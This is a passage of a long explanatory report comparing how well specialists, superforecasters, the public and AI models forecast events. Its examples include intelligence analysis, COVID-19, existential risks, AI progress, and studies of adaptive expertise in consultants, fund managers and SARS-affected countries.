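Poast also doubts that yes-or-no forecasts measure what specialists know. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale conflict, but the great powers of western and central Europe did not go back to war. His argument assumed that NATO would dissolve, and NATO grew instead. Yes-or-no scoring would count his forecast as a miss, although his reasoning might have been right. Nobody can check that reasoning against events, because a conditional forecast can't be tested if its condition is never met.

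### Canadian intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts make forecasts as part of their job and must defend what they write. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts written between 2005 and 2011 by fifteen analysts in the Middle East and Africa Division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. The internal versions of the analysts' reports gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the division checked what had happened.

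The analysts' AUC was 0.94, and their average Brier score was 0.074. They were also underconfident. Events they thought likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident on harder and more important questions, probably because a confident mistake on those questions would have hurt them most.

Senior analysts discriminated better than juniors, with an AUC of 0.951 against 0.909. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, a senior analyst would put them in the wrong order about 5% of the time and a junior about 9%. Experience made no clear difference to calibration. This is some of the best evidence that experience helps people to forecast world events, but it has several weaknesses:

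- "Senior" generally meant more than four years in the unit, sometimes adjusted for similar earlier work, so the comparison shows nothing about the benefit of a thirtieth year.
- Analysts chose what to forecast, so seniors and juniors answered different questions. The comparison did not allow for the difficulty of the questions, which also affected discrimination.
- Managers reviewed every forecast, and colleagues often contributed. A senior analyst's forecast might be better because more people had improved it.
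- The statistical test treated the 1,514 forecasts as independent, but they came from 15 people. One or two weak juniors could have produced much of the gap.

Mandel and Barnes note that the analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's book. The figures are hard to compare, because Tetlock chose difficult questions, many of which looked years ahead, while the analysts wrote their own and mostly looked less than a year ahead. No outsiders answered the analysts' questions, so we don't know whether an informed newspaper reader would have scored almost as well.

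Easy questions do not explain the analysts' good results, according to a follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017). If they did, forecasts made with near certainty should have been the best at separating events that happened from those that did not, but they were worse at this than the others. However, 1,609 of the study's 3,622 forecasts were too vague to score.

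The forecast events were also not rare, since the Canadian scores imply that either about 40% or about 60% of them happened. Senior analysts may be better at judging whether a familiar alliance will last another six months, but that is a much more ordinary skill than foreseeing a revolution.

### The Good Judgment Project and its superforecasters

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a public forecasting tournament. Five university-based teams competed over four years, answering questions such as whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before a given date. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, whose forecasters were volunteers.

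The new project selected people by how accurate their forecasts had been, whereas *Expert Political Judgment* had mostly compared them by what they knew. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers the project's first two years, in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Participants who did well tended to keep doing well. The best predictors of accuracy included cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness, along with short training in probability and working in a team.

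Each year the project named the top 2% of its forecasters *superforecasters* and put them in teams with one another. They became more accurate the next year, whereas forecasters who had merely been lucky would have fallen back toward the average. Some of this improvement must have come from working with other strong forecasters, so the results do not measure individual talent alone.

Superforecasters were informed outsiders on most questions, but they were not typical ones. The participants were already above average in intelligence and political knowledge, and the superforecasters were the few with the best records. Comparing them with specialists chosen for their credentials therefore mixes the effect of expertise with the effect of selection for accuracy. A fair comparison would choose the specialists for accuracy too.

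The project also provides little evidence about distant events, because most of its questions closed within one to six months. Open Philanthropy reproduces results for forecasts made up to a little over a year ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance, while superforecasters did substantially better, and about as well as they did at 125 days.

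### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius wrote that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. The claim goes well beyond the published evidence, but it spread widely, and people still cite it as proof that talented amateurs beat experts.

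The main evidence is a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and colleagues. It compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with those of the intelligence community's *prediction market*, where staff with security clearance traded contracts that paid out if an event happened. A contract's price was taken as the market's probability for the event. On 139 questions from late 2013 to mid-2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

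That method pooled forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters, gave more weight to people with better records, and then pushed the combined figure toward 0 or 100%. That last step can improve accuracy because people often hold different pieces of evidence. If several people each say 70% for different reasons, the reasons together may justify 85%. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, acknowledge that no data directly compare superforecasters with the analysts' market, and that their company's website had contributed to the confusion.

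*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, argues that much of the gap came from how the forecasts were combined. The volunteers' prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, while a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. The project's researchers also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several of their other methods came within 2% of it.

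The analysts may not have been specialists on the questions either. One commenter on the Arb review, who had co-written a white paper on forecasting platforms, points out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. Staff chose their own questions, and some may have used the market as a break from their work. The study shows that volunteers without secret information could match cleared intelligence staff on these questions when both used the same method, but it provides little evidence about whether a specialist beats an outsider on the specialist's own subject.

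*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the prediction market with the intelligence community's written reports, which is closer to analysts' normal work, and found the market more accurate. Because the reports used words instead of numbers, other analysts estimated the probabilities their writers meant. In *Too soon to tell* (2019), Mandel replied that the study could not establish which was more accurate. The market may attract analysts who like forecasting and are better at it, and those who write reports face more pressure to justify themselves. The readers' estimates also had average Brier scores ranging from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports' apparent accuracy may have depended on who was reading them.

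Researchers can separate the effect of expertise from the effect of method only if specialists and outsiders answer the same questions in the same format, and their answers are combined in the same way. Later tournaments on pandemics, AI and other catastrophic risks came closer to meeting these conditions.

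## Who best foresaw the COVID-19 pandemic and the advance of AI?

Researchers have asked specialists and outsiders the same questions about the COVID-19 pandemic and about AI, and many of the outcomes are now known. The pandemic was rare but had precedents, although the virus was new. The advance of AI has fewer precedents. No machine had ever reached the gold-medal standard at a mathematics olympiad, although scores on easier tests had been rising for years.

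People made these pandemic forecasts after the virus had begun to spread, so the results show how well they judged the pandemic's size. They don't show who had expected a pandemic.

### British experts and the public in April 2020

For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public for four estimates about the state of the pandemic at the end of 2020. Everyone also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. The researchers found the experts through social media. Most were statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, while 19 were epidemiologists and one was a virologist. Some laypeople found the instructions hard to follow, so the researchers mainly compared the experts with the 524 laypeople who scored in the top quarter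 on a numeracy test.

The table gives each group's median estimate and, in brackets, the share of people whose range contained the outcome.

| At the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
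| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |

The experts were closer than laypeople on every question, and age and gender did not explain their lead. But the median expert still expected fewer than half of the deaths that occurred. A well-calibrated person's ranges would have contained three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' ranges contained an average of 1.8, those of numerate laypeople 0.7 and those of the public as a whole 0.5.

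The experts' lead was smallest on the number of UK deaths, the question that mattered most to the public. A typical expert's estimate was wrong by a factor of 2.5 and a typical numerate layperson's by a factor of 3.3, a gap that could be due to chance. On the worldwide death rate among the infected, the factors were 2.0 and 5.6. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have known the early published estimates of that rate. If so, much of their advantage came from information that a layperson could have looked up rather than from practice at judging epidemics.

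The researchers also did not compare experts with long and short careers, and they counted statisticians who had never worked on an infectious disease as experts. The study therefore shows that people in relevant occupations knew more, but not that years in the job helped. The questions overlap, because only the deaths were counted directly. The researchers worked out the other three outcomes from one team's estimates of how deadly the virus was, so any error in those estimates would affect three rows of the table.

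Other surveys from the same weeks found similar underestimates. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that British healthcare workers made better predictions than other people in March 2020, but that their estimates were still far too low. Recchia and colleagues cite a German survey of the public. The number of deaths passed its median estimate for the end of the year 16 days later.

Experts sometimes overestimate an epidemic, as they did with the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Only 37% of the published forecasts were between 50% and 150% of the actual number of deaths, and four of the seven forecasts meant as best cases were still too high. An epidemic can grow by a constant proportion for weeks and then slow down when people change their behaviour, so a small error about the rate or the turning point becomes a large error in the total. The experts' ranges for both Ebola and COVID-19 were too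 narrow for this much uncertainty.

### American modellers, week by week

A narrower group of specialists did better. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed 41 researchers who had spent much of their careers building or interpreting models of infectious disease. Between 15 and 22 of them answered each of 13 surveys from February to May 2020, and McAndrew and Reich averaged their probability distributions into a single forecast, called a *linear pool*.

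In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the specialists' pooled forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The count on 31 December was 336,802. In late March, a computer model used by the federal government predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. There was too little data then for a model to work well, and the specialists' judgement was the better guide.

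The pool's central estimates were still too low, ranging from 150,000 to a little over 250,000 deaths across five surveys. The outcome fell inside the pool's range every time, but the ranges were very wide, with lower ends from 6,000 to 118,000 and upper ends from 517,000 to 1.7 million.

The specialists also forecast the number of reported cases at the end of each week. Their first four forecasts were 51% too low on average. From 9 March, McAndrew and Reich told the participants the results of their earlier predictions, and the remaining nine forecasts were within 2.5% on average. This improvement fits the theory of feedback, but the task may also have become easier as testing expanded and the epidemic's growth slowed in the spring. Overestimates and underestimates also cancel out in this kind of average.

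Individual modellers were much more overconfident than the pool, and their forecasts were usually less accurate. Recchia and colleagues examined a survey of 16 and 17 March in which 18 modellers forecast the number of cases that would be reported by 29 March. The true figure, 139,061, was higher than 15 of them had thought possible. The pool's 80% ranges also missed the outcomes for 22 and 29 March. In McAndrew and Reich's later analysis, however, the pool's 90% ranges for the end of each week contained the outcome all 13 times. Combining the forecasts probably helped because the modellers disagreed, and a few high estimates raised the upper end of the range.

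It was also hard to tell which modeller to consult. Individual modellers' accuracy varied so much from survey to survey that giving more weight to those with better records did not significantly improve the pooled forecast. The pooled forecast scored in the top half of all forecasts on 36 of 44 questions, although it was rarely the best.

McAndrew and Reich compared the specialists with an "unskilled forecaster", a benchmark that spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest figures any expert had proposed. The typical specialist forecast weekly cases worse than this benchmark in the first five surveys and better in seven of the last eight. The name "unskilled" is a little misleading, because a real outsider would not have known the experts' range. When the typical specialist did worse than the benchmark, they were too confident in one part of a range that the specialists as a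 group had roughly right.

In some of the surveys, the modellers forecast what would happen under different policies. In late April and May, for example, they forecast cases in Georgia, Texas and Washington with and without the lifting of restrictions. McAndrew and Reich judged which policy was closer to what each state did. The forecasts for those policies were off by 5% to 23%, and the forecasts for the other policies by 54% to 76%. This is some evidence that specialists understood the causes of the epidemic, but the policies in the questions only roughly matched what Georgia and Washington did. Georgia extended its stay-at-home order only for people at high risk, and Washington reopened 25 of its 39 counties.

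### Outsiders and computer models

People with a forecasting record but no medical background are a stronger comparison than the general public. On 4 and 5 May 2020, McAndrew and Reich's specialists gave a median forecast of 256,000 American deaths by the end of the year, while users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gave 197,000. The specialists' forecast was closer to the outcome. Both groups' 80% ranges contained the outcome, but the specialists' range extended to 1.2 million and the Metaculus users' to 460,000. The Metaculus users might therefore have scored better under a rule that rewards narrow ranges. Recchia and colleagues also mention an evaluation in which Metaculus forecasters appeared to beat infectious-disease modellers on several questions about COVID-19.

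Computer models became harder to beat once there was more data. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes two comparisons, one covering Germany and Poland and the other the United Kingdom. People forecast COVID-19 cases better than the models, but forecast deaths worse than a combination of models. Both results held for self-declared experts alone. A likely reason is that deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so a model can calculate them from cases that have already happened. Predicting cases requires guessing how people and governments will behave, which a model cannot calculate from last week's figures.

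Igor Grossmann and colleagues reported in 2023 that social scientists forecast social change during the pandemic no better, on average, than simple benchmarks did.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to the institute and Bridget Williams, the 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, the generalists with the best records in earlier tournaments. Participants first made their own forecasts, then joined teams to explain their reasoning and try to persuade one another, and then made final forecasts.

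The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose outcomes were known when the institute scored them in 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the gap between an average performer and one in the bottom 3%.

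This is much like the result of *Expert Political Judgment*, in which specialists and well-informed outsiders were about equally accurate and briefly instructed students were far less accurate. But equal accuracy reflects slightly better on the specialists here, because the superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy and the experts for their knowledge. Knowing the subject may have made up for the experts' lesser skill at forecasting.

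### AI moved faster than expected, climate technology slower

The superforecasters and experts disagreed most revealingly about AI. Four of the scored questions were about how well AI systems would do on tests. Three of them covered MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. The fourth was when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. An AI first did so in July 2025.

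| What happened | Probability from AI specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| *Average* | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, but the specialists gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. Both had a warning. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores that its author had commissioned. The author checked the first set in mid-2022, at about the time the tournament was running. The true scores were at the far upper end of what those forecasters had thought possible. The author and the experts the author talked to had also underestimated progress.

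Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology, specialists by more than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists.

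In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' where progress turned out fast and less accurate where it turned out slow. AI specialists may have noticed something that outsiders missed. But people may also tend to expect a lot from a technology they work on, and so look prescient whenever it does well. Recruitment could have had a similar effect, because the institute found some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, whose members may expect AI to advance quickly. Two fields are too few to choose between these explanations.

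Large differences on a few surprising questions can also disappear in an overall score. Suppose the Olympiad question had been a yes or no question. The specialists' 8.6% would have earned a Brier score of 0.835 and the superforecasters' 2.3% a score of 0.955, so the specialists would have led by 0.12. Now suppose both groups also forecast some rare events that did not happen, with the specialists giving each one 10% and the superforecasters 5%. The superforecasters would gain only 0.0075 on each, but 16 such events would erase the specialists' lead. A group that often overestimates risks slightly can therefore score the same as one that occasionally underestimates them badly. Which error matters more depends on what the forecasts are for.

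### Why simple rules did so well

Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change scores very well on such questions, while anyone who gives a disaster a small probability loses a little accuracy when it does not happen.

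The same "no change" rule must have failed completely on the Olympiad, since no AI had won gold before. Simple rules are good benchmarks for ordinary years, but their record over 38 short-range questions offers little guidance on how to prepare for exceptional events. Trend extrapolation beat the forecasters even though they could have extended the same trends themselves. Apparently, their extra knowledge led them to adjust the trends in ways that made their forecasts worse on average.

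The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. As with the American modellers, the gain from combining forecasts was larger than the gap between specialists and generalists.

### Disasters that nobody can score yet

The tournament was mainly about the rest of the century. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which gives the first results, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster said 9% and 1%.

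Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of debate, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Perfectly rational people should move closer in their views when they exchange evidence. The researchers therefore think it more likely that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when they were less likely to be proved wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most convinced that AI is dangerous made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

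Different theories might also explain the disagreement. Someone can believe that AI will become extremely dangerous after it passes some threshold, and that little unusual will happen before then. If so, believers and sceptics would make much the same forecasts for 2025, and no outcome that year could show who was right.

Williams and the institute report that several teams of forecasters used history to estimate the chance of a natural disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. They put it at about 0.3% to 0.35% a year, or 20% to 24% by 2100, but the figure depended on how far back they looked and which epidemics they counted. Most forecasters then lowered it because medicine has improved. For most kinds of attack with biological weapons, the teams found no past cases that counted, so their base rate was zero and they had to reason about who would want such weapons and how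 hard they are to make.

The two groups mostly agreed about particular dangers, such as a laboratory escape or an attack by a state, but disagreed widely about the total risk. The specialists in biological risk put the chance of extinction by disease at 1.01%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.012%, more than 80 times lower. Williams and the institute suggest that one or both groups did not connect their overall estimate with their estimates of its parts. Alternatively, the specialists may have been thinking of something the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. But only seven biological specialists answered the final survey, and eight of the original 14 were graduate students, so their estimate hardly reflects long experience.

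The institute had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range estimates to believe, but the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Participants differed little in skill, and 38 questions measure it imprecisely, so even a real connection might not have shown up. Still, the results so far give no basis for saying that the best short-range forecasters were more optimistic or pessimistic about the century than the others.

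More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. For example, in 2022 the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

### The odds of a famous theorem

The institute has since asked for forecasts about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, known as LEAP, that includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Over the first three surveys, the experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though the experts expected slightly more progress. Forecasts hardly differed between kinds of expert.

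In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000, and people had solved only one of them. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates.

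One of the other six was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that was found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

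The panel's figures were not quite forecasts of when a proof would appear, because the prize's rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. In the one earlier case, the gap was more than seven years. Many panellists with low forecasts pointed this out and thought it made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible. For anyone who took the question to be about the award, a forecast of 20% by 2030 meant a 20% chance that a solution would be published by about the end of 2028.

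The waiting period cannot explain all of the caution. If everyone had applied it strictly, the forecast for 2027 would have been close to zero, because the solution would have had to appear within a few months of the survey. The median was 10%, so many panellists must have ignored the rule or taken the question to be about the solution itself. They also gave other reasons for caution. One mathematician argued that a gifted student can solve an olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others noted that AI systems were solving fewer than 10% of the hardest problems on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-style questions, or thought that the current kind of AI could not produce new concepts.

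One solution in 25 years implies about an 18% chance of another within five years, whether by a person or a machine, so the median expert's 20% is close to the base rate. The panellists who gave higher probabilities thought that AI had made the base rate irrelevant. The Riemann proof came about 14 months after the survey, which counts in their favour.

Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so the Riemann proof alone does not show that the panel was badly calibrated. The panel's disagreement is more informative. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less, but neither profession nor eminence in the relevant field distinguished those who thought such a result quite likely. In June 2025 the president of the Clay institute thought that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of the problems. In January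 2025 the head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind had said that his company and its partners were close to solving one, within a year or a year and a half. His forecast was much closer, although the problem he meant was later identified as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the flow of fluids, and the Riemann proof came from another company 22 months after he spoke.

People inside AI companies have the advantage of knowing about unpublished results. They also have a commercial reason to promise a lot, and panellists with low forecasts tended to dismiss their statements. Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel rejected the laboratory leaders' predictions that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029. Most of that period is still to come, so nobody can score those predictions yet.

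### Forecasts of longer tasks, and a forecast that was too high

The panel has also forecast METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task that an AI model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

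On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the measure had risen by most of the amount that the median expert expected over eight months, and it had already passed the public's median forecast.

Superforecasters, who were sceptical about AI in 2022, have been changing their minds faster than the experts, apparently because of the benchmark results. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 means the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's barely changed. On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress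 than the experts do. For example, they thought an AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

Forecasters sometimes expect too much of AI. In METR's 2025 trial, machine-learning specialists and economists both predicted that AI tools would save experienced software developers a lot of time, but the developers took longer with the tools than without them. Forecasters may find it harder to predict how much a tool will help a skilled person than how it will score on a test, though they have tended to underestimate test scores. Later tools probably do save time, so the forecasts may have been wrong partly because they were too early.

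### AI models as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI models' forecasts with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had an average Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better), and models had overtaken the median member of the public. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. A later update, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, puts superforecasters at 70.6% and the best models at 67.9% on a rescaled score where higher is better.

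Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that the models have caught up. Its *Not So Fast* reports that they have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, but acknowledges that the sample is small. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of professional forecasters also outscored a team of the best AI programs in all four quarters of contests on Metaculus between mid-2024 and mid-2025, although one of the gaps could have been chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected models to beat their benchmark by 2028, sooner than the experts (2030) or the public (2033) did.

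These models are trained on an enormous range of text but have no work experience in any field. They come close to superforecasters, which suggests that wide general knowledge is enough for much of the accuracy people achieve on short-range questions. This does not show how the models or superforecasters would compare with specialists on a question like the spread of nuclear weapons, where specialists had the advantage.

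## Which kinds of experience and training carry over to unfamiliar events?

In most of the comparisons so far, people's years of work had little relation to how well they judged rare or new events. What they did in those years may matter more. Of two doctors who have each treated 20,000 patients, one may have seen the same few complaints and the other a wide range of diseases.

### Routine and adaptive experts

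In *Two Courses of Expertise* (1984), the psychologists Hatano and Inagaki distinguished *routine experts* from *adaptive experts*. Routine experts are fast and accurate at a procedure, but only while the materials and conditions stay the same. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedure works, and can explain it, judge which variations are sound, and change the method when conditions change.

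Hatano and Inagaki use growing plants as an example. Someone who raises African violets in a greenhouse with automatic heating and humidity can become very good at following the instructions without learning much about the plant. A traditional farmer faces different weather and diseases every year, has to adjust, and sees what the adjustments do. The farmer therefore has a rough theory of the plant to work from in an unusual year.

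Exceptional skill at a routine task can carry over very little to other tasks. The best abacus users learn to calculate without an abacus by picturing one. In Hatano's research, they could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards, but their memory for letters and names of fruit was ordinary.

Hatano and Inagaki suggested that three things encourage adaptive expertise: conditions that vary naturally, stakes low enough for people to experiment, and colleagues who value understanding over speed. They called this speculation. Their evidence included an experiment in which students translated a letter. Those who expected an assessment took longer and looked up more words than the others, but did less to spell out what the writer had left implicit. If this result holds more widely, it is a problem for dangerous occupations. Surgeons and pilots have good reasons to stick to the standard method, so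 they rarely find out what happens when someone departs from it.

The idea of adaptive expertise can easily become circular. Bohle Carbonell, Stalmeijer and colleagues (2014) describe it as what allows people to perform at a high level when tasks and methods change, so adaptive experts cope well with change by definition. A useful study has to pick out a kind of experience first and then check whether people who have had it cope better with change.

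### Consultants and restaurant managers

Barnett and Koslowski (1997), in *Deep Processing and Expertise*, interviewed restaurant managers, general business consultants, professors of philosophy or social science, and undergraduates who were not studying business. They asked everyone open-ended questions about how to handle a series of problems at an imaginary restaurant. The researchers recorded whether people reached the best solutions and how much they reasoned about causes.

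The consultants had no direct experience of restaurants, but on the major problems that a restaurant typically faces, they reasoned more about causes and gave better answers than the restaurant managers. The professors, who had no business experience, did better than the undergraduates. The researchers' later paper, *Adaptive expertise* (2002), also reports that consultants did better than managers and undergraduates on novel restaurant problems. It attributes the difference to the consultants' work experience, after considering other factors such as education.

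Barnett and Koslowski's explanation is that consultants have more varied experience. A manager who has run one restaurant for years has seen little change in its location, menu or type of customer, and so cannot easily tell which of them matters. A consultant who has watched a hotel, a shop and a factory lose customers for different reasons can compare the causes.

The study cannot rule out that the consultants already differed from the managers before they entered consulting, because nobody assigned people to their careers. Consulting firms look for people who can analyse an unfamiliar business in conversation, which is close to what the interviews measured. The task may also have put the managers at a disadvantage, because they had to talk about a restaurant rather than run one, and experienced people often cannot put what they know into words.

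In the 1997 results, the consultants' reasoning about causes declined more than the other groups' when the questions turned to rare situations, such as the outbreak of a war. Barnett and Koslowski take this as evidence that the consultants were not simply more intelligent, since intelligence should have helped with every question. But the other groups may have declined less because they reasoned less about causes to begin with, as with the novice bridge players under new rules. People who did reason about causes still seemed to give better answers to the rare questions, so the consultants' difficulty was in applying that reasoning to such unfamiliar situations.

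### Fund managers who had been through a slump

One bad event may teach more than years of ordinary work. Kempf, Manconi and Spalt (2014), in *Learning By Doing*, tested this on 4,024 managers of share funds between 1992 and 2012. They divided shares into 12 industries and counted an industry as suffering a "shock" in any quarter when it performed worst. They counted managers as gaining experience of an industry if it suffered a shock while it made up more than a tenth of their fund.

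The same manager could therefore be experienced in banking and inexperienced in health care. Kempf and colleagues compared each manager's results in the two kinds of industry in the same quarter, so differences in general talent, age or education cannot explain the results. Managers did better in industries where they had been through a shock. This advantage appeared only after the shock and was larger when the industry slumped again. Managers who had held little of the industry during a shock gained no advantage from it, and there was only weak evidence that managers learned from booms.

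The size of the advantage depends heavily on the comparison. The figures below are before fees and adjusted for risk.

| What the researchers compared | Advantage of experience, per year |
|---|---|
| All holdings in industries where the manager had experience with all other holdings | about 4% |
| The same manager's holdings in the same quarter | about 5.5% |
| The same, after removing whatever affected the whole industry that quarter | 0.9% |

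About five-sixths of the advantage disappears in the last row. If an industry's shares do unusually well after a slump, everyone who holds them gains, including managers who have never seen a slump before. Kempf and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for the industry's earlier returns, and the result changed little, but the comparison in the last row is stricter.

Experienced fund managers seem to retain some skill. Shares that managers bought did better over the next quarter than shares they sold, and the gap was 0.38 percentage points wider where the manager had experience. This held within the same industry and quarter. Investors gained little, however, because the funds with the most experienced managers only broke even after fees.

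These shocks were neither new nor rare. One industry comes last every quarter, so each does about once every three years on average, and some "shocks" were quarters in which the industry's shares rose. The study also measured only lessons that managers applied to the same industry. Cici, Gehde-Trapp and colleagues (2018), in *The Investment Value of Fund Managers’ Experience outside the Financial Sector*, found that managers who had worked in another industry before finance were good at picking that industry's shares. Their knowledge carried over to a very different job, but it was still about the same industry.

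### Places with a history of SARS

SARS, a disease caused by a close relative of the COVID-19 virus, killed 774 people in an outbreak that began in late 2002. Ru, Yang and Zou (2020), in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, asked whether places that had suffered from SARS reacted differently to COVID-19 at the start of 2020. They compared 178 countries and territories outside mainland China, ten of which had recorded SARS deaths.

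In the last 12 days of January 2020, when most of the 178 places had no confirmed case of COVID-19, people in places with SARS deaths were already searching Google for "coronavirus" much more than people in similar places without them. Their search score was about 19 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, where the average place scored 9. Their governments also reacted more strongly as cases rose. Each time confirmed cases grew 2.7-fold, the chance that a government would close all schools on a given day rose about 1.8-fold in places without SARS deaths and 3.8-fold in places with them. Ru and colleagues add in the version published in 2021 that people in places with SARS experience complied better with social distancing rules.

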